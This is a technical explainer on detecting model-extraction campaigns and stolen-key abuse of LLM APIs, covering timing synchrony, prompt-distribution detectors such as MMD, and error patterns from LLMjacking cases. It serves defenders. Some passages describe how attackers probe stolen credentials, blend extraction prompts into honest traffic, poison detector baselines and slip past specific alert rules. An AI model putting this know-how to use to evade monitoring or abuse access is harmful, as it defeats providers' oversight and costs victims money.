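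In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions of their own work with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The sessions contained about 350,000 model calls, or roughly 80 each. The calls came in long automatic runs, with pauses set by the people using the agents. Long pauses are also common in production. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that agents' sessions spent far more time idle than executing. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) found that in 12% of tasks whose calls ran one after another, a single gap took up more than half of the duration. In the second series in the table above, the longest gap takes up 90%.

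### From regular timing to abuse

An analyst who sees an account sending a request every 60 seconds may suspect abuse. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. The account's requests arrive at nearly equal gaps.
2. People do not send requests at nearly equal gaps, so a program is sending them.
3. Honest customers rarely use programs to send requests.
4. Therefore the account is probably abusive.

Given enough gaps between requests, the service can measure whether they arrive at regular intervals. Regular timing usually indicates a program, since people stop to read, think and take breaks. But an API is made for programs, so automated requests don't necessarily indicate an attack. A company may check every minute that its chatbot still works, and a benchmark company may start its tests at the same time each night.

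A rule based on this argument would mostly flag honest customers. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts are abusive, and 60% of the abusive accounts and 20% of the honest ones have regular timing. The rule flags 60 abusive accounts and 19,980 honest ones, so its precision is 0.3%. The third premise is more plausible for a chat website where people are supposed to type, so regular timing deserves more attention there.

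Bursts are also weak evidence of an attack, because agents, batch jobs and retries all produce them. Irregular timing doesn't show that a customer is honest, either. A reseller's buyers may be people, who send requests irregularly, and the gaps between requests from a program that doubles its wait each time can have a coefficient of variation near that of a random stream.

A change in an account's usual timing is more useful. If an account has sent its requests during office hours for a year and then starts sending one every minute through the night, somebody may have stolen its key, or the customer may have scheduled a new job.

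### Synchrony between accounts

A simple way to measure synchrony between two accounts is to count each account's requests per minute and calculate the correlation between the two sets of counts. The correlation is positive if the accounts tend to be busy in the same minutes, negative if one tends to be busy when the other is idle, and near zero if their activity is unrelated.

Matching timing across accounts is stronger evidence than regular timing within one account, because many legitimate customers use programs that send requests regularly. Two unconnected customers have no obvious reason to share detailed timing. Suppose each is active in 24 randomly chosen minutes of the day. On average, they will share 24 × 24 ÷ 1,440 = 0.4 of those minutes. If they share 20, chance is not a plausible explanation. Anthropic cited coordinated timing across accounts as part of its case against DeepSeek.

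Two customers whose requests coincide too often for chance may still have an honest reason, most commonly that both run jobs at set times. If their hourly jobs start on the hour, they will be active in the same 24 minutes each day. Anthropic shifts scheduled tasks in Claude Code because many would otherwise call the API at the same moment, and its desktop version gives each hourly task a fixed delay of up to ten minutes. Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks* describes a coding agent whose hourly tasks start on the hour, plus a random delay of under two minutes. Even with these delays, two unrelated customers of the same product can repeatedly send requests at about the same time.

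Other events can also make traffic from unrelated accounts change at the same time. Programs may all retry after an outage. A new model can draw honest customers within a day, much as MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a Claude release, according to Anthropic. A slow server delays everyone's answers, so unrelated accounts have more requests in progress at once. Khilar found that counting only request starts avoids this last error. For the others, an analyst can compare two accounts' traffic with everyone else's at the same moment and look for similarities between the two that the overall traffic doesn't explain.

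Accounts under common control do not always act at the same moment. If one program alternates between two keys and waits for each answer, the keys are never busy together. Khilar's method can detect such turn-taking with a ratio:

R = variance of the group's total requests in progress ÷ sum of the variances for each key

R is 1 when keys are independent. It is below 1 when keys are used in turn, because one becomes busy as another goes idle and the total hardly changes. It is above 1 when keys tend to be busy at the same time. For example, if eight workers spread their requests at random over 40 keys and each worker is waiting for an answer 80% of the time, R is about 0.2.

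Khilar tested this and related measures on three hours of real traffic from Chutes, with simulated groups of accounts added. The method started with a fifth of a group's accounts, as if another alarm had already identified them, and ranked all other accounts by how well their timing fitted with those. For four kinds of group, after 20 minutes of data, a randomly chosen member ranked above a randomly chosen outsider at least 94% of the time. In earlier laboratory tests with other ways of dividing up the work, the figure was lower, and in one case only 50%, no better than chance.

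In one of the four successes, the accounts belonged to a simulated honest company that spread a queue of jobs over several keys. The method found these accounts as readily as it found those of a campaign, because timing shows only that accounts share machinery, so the evidence of extraction has to come from the original alarm.

Searching without such an alarm worked less well. It failed to find a simulated group in any of the three hours, but found 46 real accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests. If the requests had been distributed at random, the counts would typically have differed from their average by about 14. Khilar concludes that one program was probably assigning requests to the accounts in turn, but does not claim that the group was abusive. In another hour, 16 accounts sent exactly 273 requests each, all to different models and at the same moments, which looks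 like a benchmark comparing models.

The more honest groups like these there are, the less useful a blind search is. If there are ten honest groups for every campaign and the search flags them all, only one alarm in eleven is correct. A provider that knows which accounts belong to the same company can exclude many of the honest groups, but resellers and shared team accounts may remain.

Khilar's tests on real traffic included only accounts with at least ten requests in the hour. Each harvester account sends about one request an hour, and the accounts in Moonshot's relay averaged about one every four hours, so those tests don't show that the method would detect either kind of account.

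## What the prompts ask for

Timing can show that one program runs several accounts, but the text of the prompts is better evidence of the program's purpose. A provider that has kept the text can compare its topics and wording with those of honest customers' prompts.

A detector can judge each prompt by itself or a window of prompts together. Single-prompt checks suit requests that are harmful in themselves, but extraction prompts seldom are. Anthropic's published example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and it became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times.

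In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested two older methods that score how odd a single text looks. They measured how often each method scored a random extraction prompt as odder than a random honest one, so guessing would score 50%. DATE, a language model trained to spot unusual text, scored 49.5%. The other method represents each prompt as an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to those of texts with similar meaning. It then uses Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the prompt lies from the average honest one, and it scored 70.1%. DATE had scored 95.9% and Mahalanobis distance 99.8% on the tasks for which they were first published.

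### Duplicates, templates and topics

The duplicate rate is the share of prompts in a window that repeat an earlier one:

duplicate rate = (prompts − distinct prompts) ÷ prompts

The result depends on what counts as the same prompt. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ignored differences in capitalization, spacing and equivalent forms of the same character when they removed duplicates from their test data for *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* A detector could use the same rule.

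The duplicate rate also depends on the length of the time window. The benchmark company sends the same 2,000 distinct prompts every night, so its duplicate rate is 0 for one night. Over 30 nights, only 2,000 of its 60,000 prompts are distinct, and the rate is 97%. The harvester has little reason to pay for the same answer twice, so its rate stays near 0. A high duplicate rate is therefore more often a sign of tests, monitoring jobs and retries than of extraction.

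SEAT, a detector first built for image models, looks for near-duplicates by counting pairs of similar queries. In Liu, Guo and Dong's version for text, two prompts count as similar if their embeddings are closer than those of 99% of honest pairs, so about 1% of the pairs in an honest window will count. A small campaign barely changes this figure, because its share of the pairs is roughly the square of its share of the prompts. A window of 1,500 prompts has 1,124,250 pairs. If 75 of the prompts (5%) closely resemble one another, they form only 2,775 pairs, or 0.25% of the total. If half the prompts do, they form 25%.

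Template share is the share of prompts that use the same fixed wording with only the details changed. Most chatbots and document-processing tools place the same instructions before every user's question, which gives the company running them a template share of 100%. The figure is more informative when several customers who say they are unconnected use the same template.

Topical spread is the range of subjects in a window. One way to measure it is to sort the prompts into topics and calculate

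effective number of topics = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared topic shares)

A window with ten equally common topics scores 10, while one with 80% of its prompts on one topic and 10% on each of two others scores 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5. Anthropic lists heavy volume in a few areas among the hallmarks of distillation. But most businesses buy access to a model for one job, and the coding agent's score would also be close to 1.

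### Unusual request parameters

Some request settings are used so rarely that their use stands out. An API may return token probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token it wrote and the most likely alternatives. It may also offer logit bias, which lets the caller make chosen tokens more or less likely. An analyst can compare the share of an account's requests that use such a setting with the share for other customers.

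Interest in these settings goes back to an attack that recovered part of a commercial model itself, whereas distillation only imitates a model's answers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes how to work out the width of a model's internal layers and the contents of its last layer from the probabilities an API returns. The simplest defence it proposes is to remove logit bias from the API, and another is to replace it with a list of forbidden tokens. It also cites legitimate uses of logit bias, such as forcing an answer into a required format or imitating the effect of further training.

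Since then, many models have stopped offering token probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a March 2026 discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support them. According to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked them since the first one, o1-preview. However, a developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, from January 2026, that both models returned token probabilities with reasoning switched off. *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* gives a working request for the 20 most likely tokens from the older GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI's official reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that parameter support can differ by model.

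An analyst should therefore compare only requests to the same model. If a model rejects the setting, the analyst can count only failed attempts. A high share may also have an ordinary explanation. The developer who tested GPT-5.1, for example, wanted the probabilities to show how confident the model was when it sorted items into categories. The metric also can't detect distillation that uses only the words of the answers, as all six extraction methods that Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared do.

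### A small share of a large window

Suppose 2% of honest prompts concern data analysis. A window of 1,500 honest prompts then holds about 30 of them. If customers choose their subjects independently, the standard deviation of that count is √(1,500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 5.4. Now suppose that a harvester's prompts, all on data analysis, replace part of the window:

| Harvester's share of the window | Its prompts | Honest prompts on the subject | Total | Standard deviations above 30 |
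|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 7.5 | 29.9 | 37.4 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 75 | 28.5 | 103.5 | 13.6 |

A count of 104 is practically impossible by chance, but roughly one in nine windows of honest traffic would have a count of 37 or more. Either count can occur without any single prompt looking suspicious.

For a window of n prompts, an honest share p and a harvester's share ρ,

excess in standard deviations = ρ × √(n × (1 − p) ÷ p)

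Finding a campaign with one-tenth the share therefore takes a window 100 times as large. In a window of 150,000 prompts, a harvester with a 0.5% share would raise the count from 3,000 to 3,735, again an increase of 13.6 standard deviations.

However, large windows also make honest changes stand out more. If customers' interest in data analysis rises from 2% to 2.5% because companies are closing their quarterly accounts, the same window will hold 3,750 such prompts, slightly more than with the harvester. The formula doesn't account for such shifts because it covers only random variation around a fixed honest share.

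The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows which subject to count. If the analyst instead watches 100 subjects and investigates any count more than three standard deviations above normal, about one in eight windows without an attack will trigger an investigation.

If a provider answers 5 million prompts a day, the harvester's 25,000 make up 0.5% of its traffic. Watching each account separately doesn't help much, because an account that sends 25 prompts a day takes 60 days to fill a 1,500-prompt window, and some providers delete text after 30 days.

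### PRADA, an early detector

In *PRADA* (2018), Juuti, Szyller and colleagues looked for extraction by examining how one client's queries related to each other. They were protecting image classifiers, models that sort pictures into classes such as digits or traffic signs. Attackers at the time often had few real pictures, so they made artificial ones by altering earlier pictures in fixed steps. These alterations left an unnatural pattern in the distances between queries.

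For each new picture, PRADA computes the distance to the nearest of the client's earlier pictures in the same class, keeping only a selection of those pictures to save memory. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and applies the Shapiro-Wilk test, which gives a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the distances follow a bell curve. Honest clients' distances should follow one closely, so PRADA raises an alarm when the score falls below a chosen threshold.

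With a threshold of 0.96, PRADA detected two attacks on a digit classifier after 120 and 130 queries and a third after 5,560, without a false alarm. It did less well on traffic signs, where a threshold of 0.87 caused no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught that attack but caused many false alarms on photographs like those a self-driving car might send as it approaches a sign. Photographs of one sign resemble each other and differ from those of the next sign, so the distances between them don't follow a bell curve either.

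PRADA relies on the attacker sending artificial queries. *D-ADD* (2025) found it unsuitable for detecting attacks that use ordinary pictures from another collection. PRADA also works badly on text. When Liu, Guo and Dong applied its original procedure to prompts, it flagged 51.6% of honest streams and 49.0% of attacking ones.

### The 2026 detector, step by step

Liu, Guo and Dong's own detector, published in June 2026, compares a window with past honest traffic and ignores the order of the prompts. It works as follows:

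1. A small language model converts every prompt in the window into an embedding.
2. The detector draws 20 batches of past honest prompts, each as large as the window.
3. It measures the difference between the window and each batch, and averages the 20 results into one score.
4. It flags the window if the score exceeds a threshold.

The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, an established statistic for deciding whether two samples come from the same source. Its square is

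MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two different prompts from the honest batch, and y and y′ are two different prompts from the window. The function k gives the similarity of two prompts, from 1 for identical embeddings down towards 0 for distant ones:

k(x, y) = exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

where d is the distance between the two embeddings and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The detector averages four versions of k with different values of σ, so that it responds to both fine and broad differences.

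As a simplified example, let k be 1 if two prompts share a subject and 0 if they don't, and suppose half of honest prompts concern cooking and half concern law. Two random honest prompts share a subject half the time, so the first average is 0.5. If the window contains a typical mix of honest prompts, all three averages are 0.5, and MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If the window contains only law prompts, they always match each other, so the second average is 1. They match honest prompts half the time, so the third is 0.5, and MMD² is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

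If only a fifth of the window comes from that law-only source, 60% of its prompts concern law. The second average is then 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, the third is still 0.5, and MMD² is 0.02, a twenty-fifth of its value for the pure attack. In general, apart from random error, an attack that makes up a share ρ of the window gives ρ² times the MMD² of a pure attack. At a share of 5%, the expected score is 1/400 of the pure-attack value, and at 0.5% it is 1/40,000.

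The detector compares 1,000 pairs of honest batches and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results. It needs no examples of attacks, which is useful because a provider has plenty of ordinary traffic but may never have seen the next attacker's prompts.

### What the tests found

Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 pairs of extraction prompts and honest prompts, with windows of 1,500. The extraction prompts came from four published methods and included medical questions, questions wrapped in a template, and text taken from Wikipedia. For each pair, 80% of the honest prompts served as the reference and the remaining 20% supplied honest test windows. They gave the older detectors the same embeddings and also calibrated them on honest traffic alone. These are the shares of windows flagged, averaged over the 14 pairs:

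| Detector | Honest windows | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% |

Mahalanobis distance detected more of the most diluted attacks than MMD but flagged almost 50 times as many honest windows. A provider with 5 million prompts a day would have about 3,300 windows to check, and would get about 10 false alarms a day from MMD and over 470 from Mahalanobis distance. The score also doesn't identify which prompts in a mixed window belong to the attack. If the attack's share is 5%, the provider would still have to find 75 attack prompts among 1,500.

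Results varied widely between the pairs around the average of 59.0%. At an attack share of 5%, the detector flagged every window in which the attacker wrapped reading-comprehension questions in a template, but only 4% for two pairs with Wikipedia-based attack prompts and honest reading-comprehension questions. The honest prompts were also less varied than a general chatbot's traffic. Only the medical pair used real chatbot conversations, while the others used standard collections such as film reviews and news articles. Wikipedia text is easier to notice among film reviews than among requests on all subjects.

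A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of honest windows, but the detector flagged only 0.3%. Liu, Guo and Dong call the setting conservative without explaining the gap, which is probably mostly due to averaging. Each result used to set the threshold compares one honest batch with one other, so an unusual batch on either side can push it up. Each test score averages comparisons with 20 reference batches, so unusual ones largely cancel out and few scores pass the threshold. When Liu, Guo and Dong used one reference batch instead of 20, false positives rose to 5.3%, close to the expected 5%. With five batches, the rate was 0.3%.

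The threshold produces fewer false alarms than allowed, which makes detection somewhat less sensitive. On five of the pairs, moving it to the 90th percentile raised detection of 5% attacks from 74.4% to 83.6% and false positives from 0 to 1.6%.

Window size had a larger effect. On the same five pairs, the detector flagged 1.2% of the 5% attacks in windows of 100 prompts, compared with 74.4% in windows of 1,500. The embedding model mattered less. Across five models, the false-positive rate ranged from 0.3% to 1.7%, and the detection rate for 5% attacks ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%.

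Attackers can choose prompts that resemble honest traffic more closely. Liu, Guo and Dong tried two such attacks on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. At a 5% share, detection fell from 84% to 70% for one attack and 78% for the other, but it stayed at 100% for shares of 10% or more. The copied models' accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%. These results are encouraging for defenders, but they cover one simple task, and more determined attackers may lose less accuracy.

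### Attack traffic in the baseline

The detector assumes that its reference traffic is honest. Liu, Guo and Dong tested this by mixing extraction prompts into the reference and calibrating the detector again. The table gives the share of windows flagged:

| Attack share in the reference | Honest windows | 5% attack | 10% attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
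| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The detector's score depends on the difference between the attack's share of the window and its share of the reference. So when the two shares differ by five percentage points, the detector flags about 60% of windows, whether the attack is in the window or the reference. When the shares are equal, it flags almost none. A provider that calibrates the detector during a campaign may therefore get many alarms about windows with no attack traffic and hardly any about the campaign.

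At 1%, the reference's false positive rate is unchanged, but detection of 5% attacks has halved. An operator who checks only for false alarms wouldn't notice the drop. Liu, Guo and Dong recommend keeping a trusted reference set and controlling what enters it.

### Does extraction need many queries?

A window detector can work only if extraction takes enough prompts to change the window. The campaigns Anthropic has described involved at least 150,000 exchanges each, but some experiments needed far fewer.

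Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the answers of a 70-billion-parameter one, and more queries evidently didn't transfer more ability. With the simplest method, the smaller model's average accuracy on six tests was 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. With another method, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 56.3% as queries rose from 100 to 10,000.

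The smaller model had already learned to follow instructions and may have had little left to gain on these tests, so this result doesn't show that 100 queries are enough to copy a strong model. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports different patterns for two small models trained on school mathematics problems. One gained 9.8 percentage points from 100 prompts and nothing further from 900, which Khilar attributes to learning the expected answer format. The other, which solved only 3.5% of the problems at the start, gained 7.5 points from 1,000 queries, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000.

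The assumption is therefore reasonable when an attacker wants to teach a model something it can't yet do. But an attacker who only needs to bring out an ability the model already has could finish with 100 prompts, less than 7% of a single window.

### Do extraction prompts differ from honest ones?

Liu, Zhao and colleagues also tested MMD as a detector on two attacks that chose their prompts differently, and got opposite results. One attack built 1,000 prompts from three starting questions, using templates and follow-up questions. MMD flagged all 20 windows. The other attack took its prompts from a collection that was 80% real users' requests to chatbots, and MMD flagged none of its 20 windows. These windows held only 50 prompts each, so MMD might have done better with larger ones. The reported false positive rate of 0 was measured on only four windows of honest traffic.

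Some campaigns consist entirely of real requests. Moonshot's relay forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, so their subjects and wording could look like those of any other customers. Khilar gives a limit for the extreme case, in which honest users sometimes form a group whose prompts are statistically identical to the campaign's. If such a group appears in a fraction π of ordinary weeks, and the detector may raise false alarms in at most a fraction α of ordinary weeks, then

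chance of detecting the campaign ≤ α ÷ π

Suppose such a group appears in 20 of every 100 ordinary weeks, and the provider accepts one false alarm per 100 weeks. Even if that alarm always fell in one of the 20 weeks, the detector would flag only one in 20 of them. It can't distinguish the campaign from the honest group, so it also has at most a 5% chance of detecting the campaign. A more sophisticated statistic can't exceed this limit if it uses only the prompts. Khilar did not test a real relay, and the assumption of identical prompts may be too strong for one, since mixing many people's conversations in one account can leave traces.

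Attackers without customers of their own have more trouble making their prompts look like those of ordinary users. In Khilar's experiments, every campaign that escaped all the detectors achieved at least 58% less improvement than an easily detected campaign. Few prompts were both useful for training and typical of ordinary users. The result comes from one small model and one mathematics test, but it agrees with the loss of accuracy that Liu, Guo and Dong found.

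### Is honest use known and stable?

The weakest assumption is that honest traffic stays the same over time. Liu, Guo and Dong split each set of honest prompts at random, so the reference and test windows came from the same source. A real provider tests new traffic against a reference built from past traffic, and its customers' interests may have changed in between.

Khilar measured the effect on about a million real messages sent to a chatbot between April 2023 and April 2024. The MMD test, set for a 1% false alarm rate, raised false alarms in 11.6% of honest windows. Thresholds set once, on early weeks, flagged 12% of later honest windows. Khilar got better results by calibrating on whole past weeks and comparing each week's traffic with that of the weeks just before it. One of Khilar's own detectors then had a false alarm rate of 0.7%. But that detector compares groups of accounts with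 each other, and most of the other methods still raised far more false alarms than intended.

Khilar also shows that a low measured false alarm rate can easily mislead. A detector that raises no false alarms in 960 independent windows very probably has a true rate below about 0.3%. But if the 960 windows come from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week share news and school deadlines, the evidence is closer to 24 independent observations, and the true rate could be as high as about 12%. Liu, Guo and Dong's 0.3% false alarm rate comes from 2,100 honest windows drawn repeatedly from a limited set of collections, so it is weak evidence about next month's traffic.

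Honest use can change suddenly, such as when many students ask about the same homework or many companies run the same published test. Khilar simulated honest groups that used three or ten accounts to work through GSM8K, a standard set of mathematics problems for testing models. One detector flagged these groups in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as it flagged extraction, because in both cases the accounts' subjects shifted together. Khilar had designed the detector to recognise machine-generated training questions, but it flagged questions written by people even more often.

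Extraction accounts made up 14–50% of the accounts observed in these tests. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both stayed within its intended false alarm rate and reliably detected campaigns. Fifty extraction accounts among 100,000 would be a share of 0.05%.

Research can also look like extraction. A medical researcher who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous advice may send thousands of questions on one subject, all in the same format, and save every answer. Someone training a rival medical model would do the same. The two can send identical prompts and differ only in how they use the answers.

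Repetition over a longer period can separate some of these cases. Over a month, 97% of the benchmark company's prompts were duplicates, which is unlikely for a harvester because it needs new answers. A researcher who runs a new test only once has no history of repeated prompts, so the provider may have to ask what the test is for.

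## Errors, rejected requests and probing for access

Comparing prompts works only for requests that reach the model, but a service also logs the requests it rejects. These help detect probing, because someone who has just stolen a key usually wants to find out what it can do before using it in earnest.

### What each error reveals

A web service reports the outcome of a request as a three-digit status code. The table uses the codes in Anthropic's *Claude API errors*.

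| Outcome | Code | What the sender learns | What the defender learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed authentication | 401 | The key is wrong, revoked or expired | Somebody is using a bad key |
| Denied permission | 403 | The key is genuine but doesn't cover this request | Which identity tried to reach what |
| Invalid parameter | 400 | Often, that the key works and a setting is wrong | A program has a fault, or somebody is testing access |
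| Rate limit | 429 | The key works but has reached a limit | Use is heavy, or a budget has run out |
| Oversized input | 413 | The request is above the size limit | A file is too big, or somebody is testing the limit |
| Server failure | 500, 504 or 529 | Little about the key | The service probably has a problem of its own |

A made-up key belongs to no account, so a failed login with one doesn't raise any customer's error rate. The provider has to count such failures by the network address they come from.

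Other services use the codes differently. Bedrock returns 403, not 401, for a key ID that AWS has no record of, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon Bedrock API Error Codes*. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists six causes of a 429: sending requests too fast, an empty prepaid balance, and four kinds of spending or usage limit. Anthropic generally returns 400, the same code as for a badly formatted request, when customers reach a spending limit they have set themselves. If a thief uses up the month's budget, the owner may therefore see the 400s and look for a bug.

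A server error can also reflect the sender's behaviour. OpenAI's *Error codes* includes a 503 labelled "Slow Down", which follows a sudden increase in the customer's own traffic. On Bedrock, however, a 503 means that the service is short of capacity, regardless of the account's quota.

Some failures don't appear as errors in the logs an analyst would check first. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, rejects oversized requests to Anthropic's own API before they reach the API servers. A streamed answer can fail after the service has sent status code 200 (success), so an error rate based on status codes would miss the failure.

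### Error rate and error pattern

The error rate is the share of requests in a window that fail:

error rate = failed requests ÷ all requests

The error pattern is which errors occur, in what order, and across how many models, keys and regions (the locations from which a cloud company offers its service). Senders with the same rate can have very different patterns, as in these invented cases:

| Sender of 40 requests | Errors | Models | Keys | Error rate |
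|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program with a misspelled setting | 40 invalid parameters | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Somebody checking which models a key can reach | 40 denials | 40 | 1 | 100% |
| Somebody testing a list of stolen keys | 37 failed logins, 2 denials, 1 invalid parameter | 1 | 40 | 100% |

In the last row, the invalid-parameter error matters most because that key has probably passed both the login and permission checks. An analyst who looked only at the most common error would miss it.

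An error followed by a success could come from either a developer or a thief. A developer who gets an error usually corrects the request and carries on with the same model, while a thief who finds a working key also goes on to make successful requests. The number of different keys or models tried is better evidence, since a developer rarely needs 40 keys.

### The Sysdig case

In May 2024, Brucato, writing for the cloud-security company Sysdig, described thieves who tested access by deliberately causing errors. They had stolen cloud credentials from a computer running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a website framework. Their script checked credentials for ten AI services, including Bedrock, OpenAI and Anthropic, without asking any model a real question.

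On Bedrock, the thieves sent an otherwise normal request to a Claude model but set the maximum length of the answer to −1, so the model generated no text. If the stolen credentials gave access to the model, Bedrock returned a ValidationException, an error stating that the length must be between 1 and 1,000,000. If they didn't, it returned an AccessDenied error.

Sysdig published a detection rule that flags an event in AWS's audit log if

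- the event comes from Bedrock,
- the operation is InvokeModel, the standard call to a model, and
- the error code is ValidationException.

The rule's threshold of one event is sensible in a cloud account that nobody uses for AI, because there should be no such errors there. In a company with fifty developers, the rule would also flag every mistyped setting.

The error code is also too general for this rule. AWS's *How do I resolve validation exceptions in Amazon Bedrock?* lists several other causes of a ValidationException, such as a wrong model name, an input that is too long or a request from an unsupported country. Even a missing permission can produce one, with a message that the account "is not authorized", so a ValidationException doesn't prove that the sender has access. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InvokeModel API errors in Amazon Bedrock?* gives almost the same message under the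 code AccessDeniedException. The audit log records the message as well as the code, so a narrower rule could look for messages about settings outside their permitted range, but it would still flag developers who made that mistake.

Brucato estimated that a thief could cost the victim $46,080 a day. At the time, Claude 2 cost $0.008 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.024 per 1,000 output tokens, an average of $0.016. Brucato took the quota to be 500,000 tokens a minute in each region and assumed that the thief used all of it in four regions:

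500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080

As Brucato notes, this is a worst case because it requires four regions to run at their limit all day. Averaging the two prices also assumes equal numbers of input and output tokens. The same calculation gives $23,040 for input tokens alone and $69,120 for output tokens alone.

### Later thefts

Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for newer models such as Claude 3 Opus. Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 attacker requests to Bedrock, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July. That is between five and six a second, so an owner who reacts to the first probe has little time.

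Attackers also began using Converse, another way of calling models on Bedrock, within 30 days of its announcement. The audit log records these calls under their own name, so a rule that matches only InvokeModel misses them. Sysdig advises detecting them separately. Some attackers also tried to enable models that the owner had never enabled, which stops the denials if it works.

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack from November 2025 that began with credentials left in publicly readable storage. The intruder at first failed to take on roles with names such as "sysadmin", and guessed at account numbers, some of which didn't belong to the victim. These failures formed a conspicuous pattern, but they involved AWS's general permissions system, so a monitor that covered only model calls would have missed them. The intruder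 later called nine models successfully.

The attack involved 19 identities within the victim's account, and the network address changed with each request. If a rule tolerates three errors per identity, 19 identities can produce 57 without an alert, so counting errors for the whole account as well is safer. Brucato and Clark also recommend watching for calls to models that nobody in the account normally uses. This works even when every call succeeds, though it will also flag a developer trying out a new model.

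A server that doesn't require keys records no failed logins, and if it also has no quotas, it records no rate-limit errors. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an attacker was using a server running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own machines, to run an automated hacking tool. The attacker needed no credentials, since Ollama doesn't require a key by default. Clark cites a count of roughly 175,000 such servers open to the internet.

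The tool did leave one trace, in its requests for at least seven models by name, including three commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Ollama doesn't offer. A server would normally answer a request for a model it doesn't have with a "not found" error. But Clark points out that the owner of an exposed server usually isn't watching its logs, and would see only a busy machine and an open port. Sysdig captured the tool's instructions because it had visibility into this server.

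### Elastic's rules for repeated errors

Elastic's rules raise an alert only after several errors. *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Validation Exception Errors by a Single User* (2024) flags a user with more than three validation errors in one minute, counted across all models. *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Attempts to use Denied Models* (2024) flags a user with more than three denials for the same model. Both rules run every ten minutes on the last 60 minutes of logs.

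Applied to InvokeModel calls, Sysdig's rule and Elastic's two give different results:

| Events within an hour | Sysdig | Elastic, validation | Elastic, denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request with an invalid setting | Alert | No alert | No alert |
| Four requests with invalid settings in the same minute | Alert | Alert | No alert |
| One denied request every ten minutes for the same model | No alert | No alert | Alert |
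| One denied request for each of 30 models | No alert | No alert | No alert |

The last row looks most like somebody exploring what a key can access, and none of the rules detects it. Elastic's denial rule counts each model separately, so it records only one denial for each of 30 models. The rule is better at detecting the job in the third row, which is probably a scheduled program that has lost its permission. Counting the number of different models each user was denied access to would instead detect the last row and miss the third.

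Elastic's validation rule has a smaller flaw. It groups errors by clock minute, so six errors within ten seconds raise no alert if three fall in one minute and three in the next. A sliding window would avoid this.

Elastic labels both rules as high severity, with a risk score of 73. It lists "legitimate misunderstanding by users" as a possible cause of false positives for both, and overly strict policies as another for the denials rule. That score is too high for four typing errors in a minute, at least in a company still learning to use Bedrock.

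Both Elastic rules use Bedrock's optional log of model calls, whereas Sysdig's rule uses the audit log. In Brucato's case, the thieves' tools checked the logging settings, and the resale software they apparently used is designed to avoid AWS keys from accounts where the optional log is turned on. Elastic's rules are therefore unlikely to work in the accounts that such thieves prefer.

### Probes that succeed

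Probing for access need not produce errors, because a prober can send harmless questions and see whether the server answers. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes a scan of decoy servers that the company had set up to look like exposed Ollama installations. Over eleven days from 28 December 2025, two network addresses opened 80,469 sessions with the decoys, 49,955 from one and 30,514 from the other. The scan tested more than 73 model endpoints, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several other companies. GreyNoise believes whoever ran the scan was looking for misconfigured proxies, servers that pass requests on to a commercial API using the owner's key.

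GreyNoise lists five texts that the scanner sent:

| Prompt | Times sent |
|---|---|
| "hi" | 32,716 |
| A question about how many states the United States has | 27,778 |
| The same question, plus today's date and the model's name | 17,979 |
| No text at all | 8,073 |
| A question about how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry" | 2,024 |

These add up to 88,570, about 10% more than the number of sessions. GreyNoise doesn't explain the difference, but some sessions may have contained more than one prompt.

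Safety filters would have no reason to block these questions, and the answers are too short to cost much. The number of errors such a scan causes depends on the target. A server with five models would reject requests for the other 68 or more. A proxy that offers every model might reject none, even though it may be the most valuable target.

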